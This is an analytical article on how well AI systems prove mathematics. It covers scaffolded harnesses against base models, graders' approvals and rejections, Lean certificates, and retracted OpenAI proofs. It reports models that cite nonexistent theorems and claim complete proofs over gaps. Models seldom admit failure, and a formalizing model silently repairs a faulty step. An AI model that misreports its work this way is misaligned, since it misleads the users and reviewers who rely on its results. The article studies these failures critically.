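In June, the UCLA harness solved the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two that the model alone had missed, but errors from OpenAI's servers made it miss one that the model had solved. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than its underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, at 52 times the cost. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer than Astra did alone, so a scaffold can miss proofs that its model would find without it.

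ProofCouncil was the only harness to beat its base model. It was also the only harness built on OpenAI's models that used other developers' models too. This may partly explain its result, because a checker is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the writer's. But ProofCouncil also spent more and, in October, had access to Astra Pro.

It is hard to tell what accounts for GPT-5.5 Pro's own five solutions. When the organisers were choosing the June problems, they tried them on ordinary GPT-5.5 at high effort with a 30-minute limit, and it solved none. Pro took an average of 39 minutes on the nine problems with a recorded time, and the extra nine minutes probably don't explain the whole difference. If Pro runs parallel copies that check one another, some of the error correction happens where outsiders can't see it.

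### Gaps at the hardest step

The referees found that many proofs covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that didn't contain the result.

Problem 3 of the second round starts with a set of weights that add up to 1, each included independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With two weights of one half and p = 0.6, the total reaches 0.6 only if both are included, which happens 36% of the time, so 0.6 isn't one of the values.

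GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness built on it relied on nearly the same two lemmas, one comparing weighted sums with simpler sums and the other estimating the simpler sums. Both attributed these lemmas to papers that don't appear to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison and noticed that a slightly weaker form of GPT-5.5 Pro's version would prove a form of an open conjecture. The harness cost $637 to run on this problem, compared with $16 for the model alone, but it still made nearly the same unsupported claims, despite whatever checking it did.

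On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and deduced the answer in a few lines. That paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the proof used a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in the exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

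Such faults occur where the model has no argument, not at random, so better proofreading would mostly lead the model to report that it has no proof instead of giving a wrong one. Checking and revising work better on minor slips, like those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs for the 2025 Olympiad.

### When the grader is a model

Research on AI graders suggests that their objections are more reliable than their approvals. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI checker compared a model's proofs with proofs by people and flagged 29 of the model's proofs as wrong. Two experts confirmed the errors in 26 of them. The other three covered square numbers, as the statement required, but the checker rejected them because the human proof also covered cubes. The model then wrote new proofs for the 26 faulty cases, using a summary of the mistake to avoid but not the human proof.

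Approvals have been less reliable than rejections. Experts accepted most of the First Proof answers that Aletheia's verifier had passed, but fewer than a third of the Erdős answers it had passed were correct. Part of the difference is that correct answers to open problems are rarer. Approving a proof is also harder than rejecting one, because a checker can reject a proof after finding one bad step but has to be right about every step to approve it.

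### Do models notice and admit their mistakes?

The strongest evidence of self-correction is Claude Opus 5's result on the 2026 Olympiad, where all 24 of its proofs passed without any scaffold. A model with less than an 88% chance of success on each proof would do that less than one time in 20. If a typical Olympiad proof has 100 steps, fewer than one step in 800 probably contained an uncorrected error. At a rate of one in 800, a 1,000-step proof would still be sound only 29% of the time. The edited reasoning behind the unit distance disproof also contains repairs, some late in the document.

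The models of mid-2026 rarely admitted failure. Of the 22 submissions that failed in First Proof's second round, the editors' summaries describe only four as open about being incomplete. A fifth was labeled a partial solution at the start but then continued as if it were complete. None of the four came from GPT-5.5 Pro, which had five failures. OpenAI's prompt may be partly to blame, because it told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left it no way to report that it was stuck.

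The harnesses did better on two problems that the model alone got wrong. On Problem 4, where GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem, ProofCouncil made some progress and reported that it had not proved the result. On Problem 5, where GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, the UCLA harness acknowledged the gap. The UCLA harness solved no more problems than the model alone, but a reader would have known not to rely on its answer to Problem 5.

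A system that declines to answer some problems can still get others wrong. In the October round, Anthropic's harness, Siege, withheld its answers to five problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, a slightly better rate. Siege doesn't seem to have separated good proofs from bad ones very well, though five answers are too few to judge it by, and the two systems used different models.

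### What Lean establishes

A proof checker removes most of this uncertainty, but only about whether a formal statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results it uses. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks this. The keyword "sorry" tells Lean to accept a claim without proof, so a reader first checks that the finished proof doesn't rely on "sorry" or extra axioms.

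A person then has to check that the formal statement matches the problem, because small conventions can change what the statement means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translation of a theorem about differences can become trivially true.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original can be easy even when the proof is very long. The statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis takes nine lines in Lean and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which Leech and colleagues say leaves little room for rigging. A number theorist can compare those nine lines with the original statement in minutes and doesn't need to read the 199-page paper to believe the theorem.

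Lean can accept a formalized proof even when the written proof is wrong, because the model translating it may fix an error along the way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 that product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

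They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's roughness using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five because it sums a different series. The paper and the Lean code also differ in both the formula and the argument for a bound on the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

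Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because the ambiguities in some texts are harder to resolve than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, however, and when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that lemma, it found the mismatch over derivatives itself in under four minutes.

### Lean during the search and after it

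How much credit Lean deserves for a result depends on when the system used it. AlphaProof and the agents on the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark could use Lean while searching for a proof, so its checks steered them away from mistakes throughout. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes another such system, Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. It ran on general models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, without special training. When a strict checker rejects errors during the search, a model only has to produce a valid next piece of the proof often enough.

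OpenAI has mostly used Lean at the end. For the ten results of August 2026, the model found the arguments, people and the model wrote the papers, and the model formalized the arguments "afterward", according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The Lean work on Navier–Stokes also started after the agents had a proof. Lean can't have suggested the main idea in such cases, but this order of work doesn't show that the model had caught all its own errors before the formal check began.

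The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found make that conclusion unreliable. A model that writes a Lean version can replace a bad step with a good one, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic, and the certificate does not record the change. To measure self-correction, a developer would have to publish the argument as it stood before formalization and a list of the steps that Lean rejected. OpenAI has not disclosed such a list for Navier–Stokes.

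### Withdrawn and repaired proofs

OpenAI published the October release before it had formalized most of the results. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean certificate by 10 October, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI said it would add more certificates. About 216 results still lacked one and depended on the model's own checking and whatever review the company had done. OpenAI's documentation warned that some of these might have problems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

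Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the first three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs as of 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen faulty proofs is a small number for such a large release, but it includes only those found in the first four days, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers.

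Rereading during a long chain of thought should catch a sign error, but this one survived. It also shows how the risk of error accumulates across papers as well as within them. If the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem and the two new papers it relies on each had a 95% chance of being sound, the final result would have an 86% chance.

### How much people can check

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments that their own project had collected on the August results. One reported an error in a proof about quantum games. The paper's formula had a bar over one symbol to show that it meant the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The flaw was in the extracted formula, not the paper's, and the project withdrew the objection.

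Those assessments contain no unresolved confirmed error in any of the ten main results, and all ten results now have Lean certificates. But the depth of review varied. Two results had only one assessment with a favourable verdict on the main proof, and one reviewer of the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture wanted major revisions because the analysis was too compressed to verify. Later research also supports some of the theorems. One theorem shows that approximating the closest point of a lattice is hard even to within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper gives a proof for much larger factors, almost up to n^(1/8), so if that paper is right, the weaker statement no longer depends on OpenAI's argument.

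The next proofs will be harder to review. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI has kept it private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The physicists want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. At 20 steps a page, the proof would have about 23,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of being sound, it could have no more than one uncorrected error per 218,000 steps on average.
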